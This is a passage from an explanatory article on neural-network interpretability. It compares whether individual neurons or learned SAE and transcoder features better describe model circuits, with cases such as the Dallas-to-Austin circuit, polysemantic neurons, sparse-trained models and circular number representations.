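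The researchers picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Anthropic found in a different model using learned features. When the researchers multiplied the activations of one group by a constant, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions they tried.

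### What the neuron circuits leave open

The agreement test sets the neurons outside the circuit to their averages, which preserves everything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The circuit therefore only has to carry what differs between the sentences, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. A circuit for a less restricted task would probably be larger.

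In the Dallas example, the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Some of the descriptions fit only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". The researchers had also removed 12 neurons that were active on almost every input. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

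A small circuit can also include polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns, HTTP requests and Korean text. The agreement sentences contain no HTTP requests or Korean, so the neuron's activity on them depends only on whether a noun is plural. It can be an important part of the circuit, but in ordinary text its activity would be a poor sign that a noun is plural.

If a model with 459,000 neurons had a different circuit of 200 neurons for each of 10,000 tasks, the average neuron would belong to about four circuits. A typical neuron would therefore have several unrelated functions, even though each circuit is small.

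The agreement circuits seem to include neurons of this kind. Arora and colleagues list the neurons in one circuit with their descriptions. One neuron has negative activations on English plural subjects, while its positive activations seem to be on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "to be able to". Treating positive and negative activations as separate units would solve the problem for that neuron, but not for all the others. The description of another neuron's positive activations alone lists "car", "short" and "interesting".

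Whether neurons serve as well as features depends on the purpose. Neurons can do as well as SAE features for finding which parts of a model matter for a given answer. They are also part of the model itself, whereas SAEs leave some of the activity unexplained, and circuits built from SAE features need extra terms to account for it. Interpretability comparisons across the whole range of activation favour features for detecting a concept wherever it occurs, which requires a unit to be inactive on everything else.

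### Models trained to have clearer neurons

Researchers have also tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing how they train the model. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced SoLU (softmax linear unit), an activation function that makes large values in a layer suppress smaller ones. Earlier Anthropic work had found a base64 neuron in models that use SoLU. Korznikov and colleagues point out that SoLU doesn't guarantee that each neuron has only one meaning, because other meanings can persist as weak activations.

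Gao and colleagues took a different approach in 2025, training weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are kept at zero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the circuits are compact enough to inspect. This restricts how neurons are connected, not how many are active at once.

Bricken's team had given up on limiting how many neurons can be active. Even with one active neuron at a time, a model can predict better by using each neuron for several contexts. But the later model with 8 active neurons per block gave more encouraging results. Korznikov and colleagues found that its neurons averaged 0.866 on an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts equally well and 0.667 for those in an ordinary model of the same width. *TopK Language Models* (2025), which studies models with a similar built-in limit, also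 describes individual neurons that represent specific concepts.

These results are compatible with the earlier argument, which depends on there being fewer neurons than contexts. With four neurons for four contexts, the model could use a separate neuron for each. The sparse model has 8,192 neurons per block and was trained on simple children's stories, so it may have had nearly enough neurons to do this. It also needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to predict equally well, and it's unclear how many it would need for general text.

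The same study also trained an ordinary MLP block to imitate a sparse one, and each neuron in the copy combined about 150 of the original neurons. If a neuron in the copy combined those originals equally, and they were active equally often, its correlation with each would be only about 0.08, even though each was an interpretable neuron in the sparse block.

### Underlying features with several dimensions

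Underlying features that vary continuously may need more than one direction. A position on a circle, for example, takes two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. A model may represent numbers this way when it does arithmetic. The 28 neurons behind addition in Llama 3.1 8B write to a space with only a few dimensions, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that they are organised by periodic patterns in the numbers.

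In this case, features could be neurons in another basis. Suppose two units read the circle along directions $\delta$ degrees apart, and every position is equally common. Before any ReLU, their correlation is $\cos\delta$. If two neurons read the circle at 0 and 90 degrees and two features read it at 45 and 135 degrees, each feature's highest correlation with a neuron is 0.71, even though the features are an exact rotation of the neurons. In 16 dimensions, with equal, uncorrelated variation along each, a rotation could leave every feature with a highest correlation of only 0.25.

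In such a case, asking which neuron a feature matches makes little sense, because neither set of axes is more correct than the other. It is better to test whether the group of neurons and the group of features span the same space, for example by predicting each group's activity from the other's.

But features and neurons sometimes divide a continuous quantity in the same way. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined eight transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B that are most active at particular character positions in a line of text. Seven of them rise and fall with position in nearly the same way as a single neuron, and most of these also have weights that match the neuron's.
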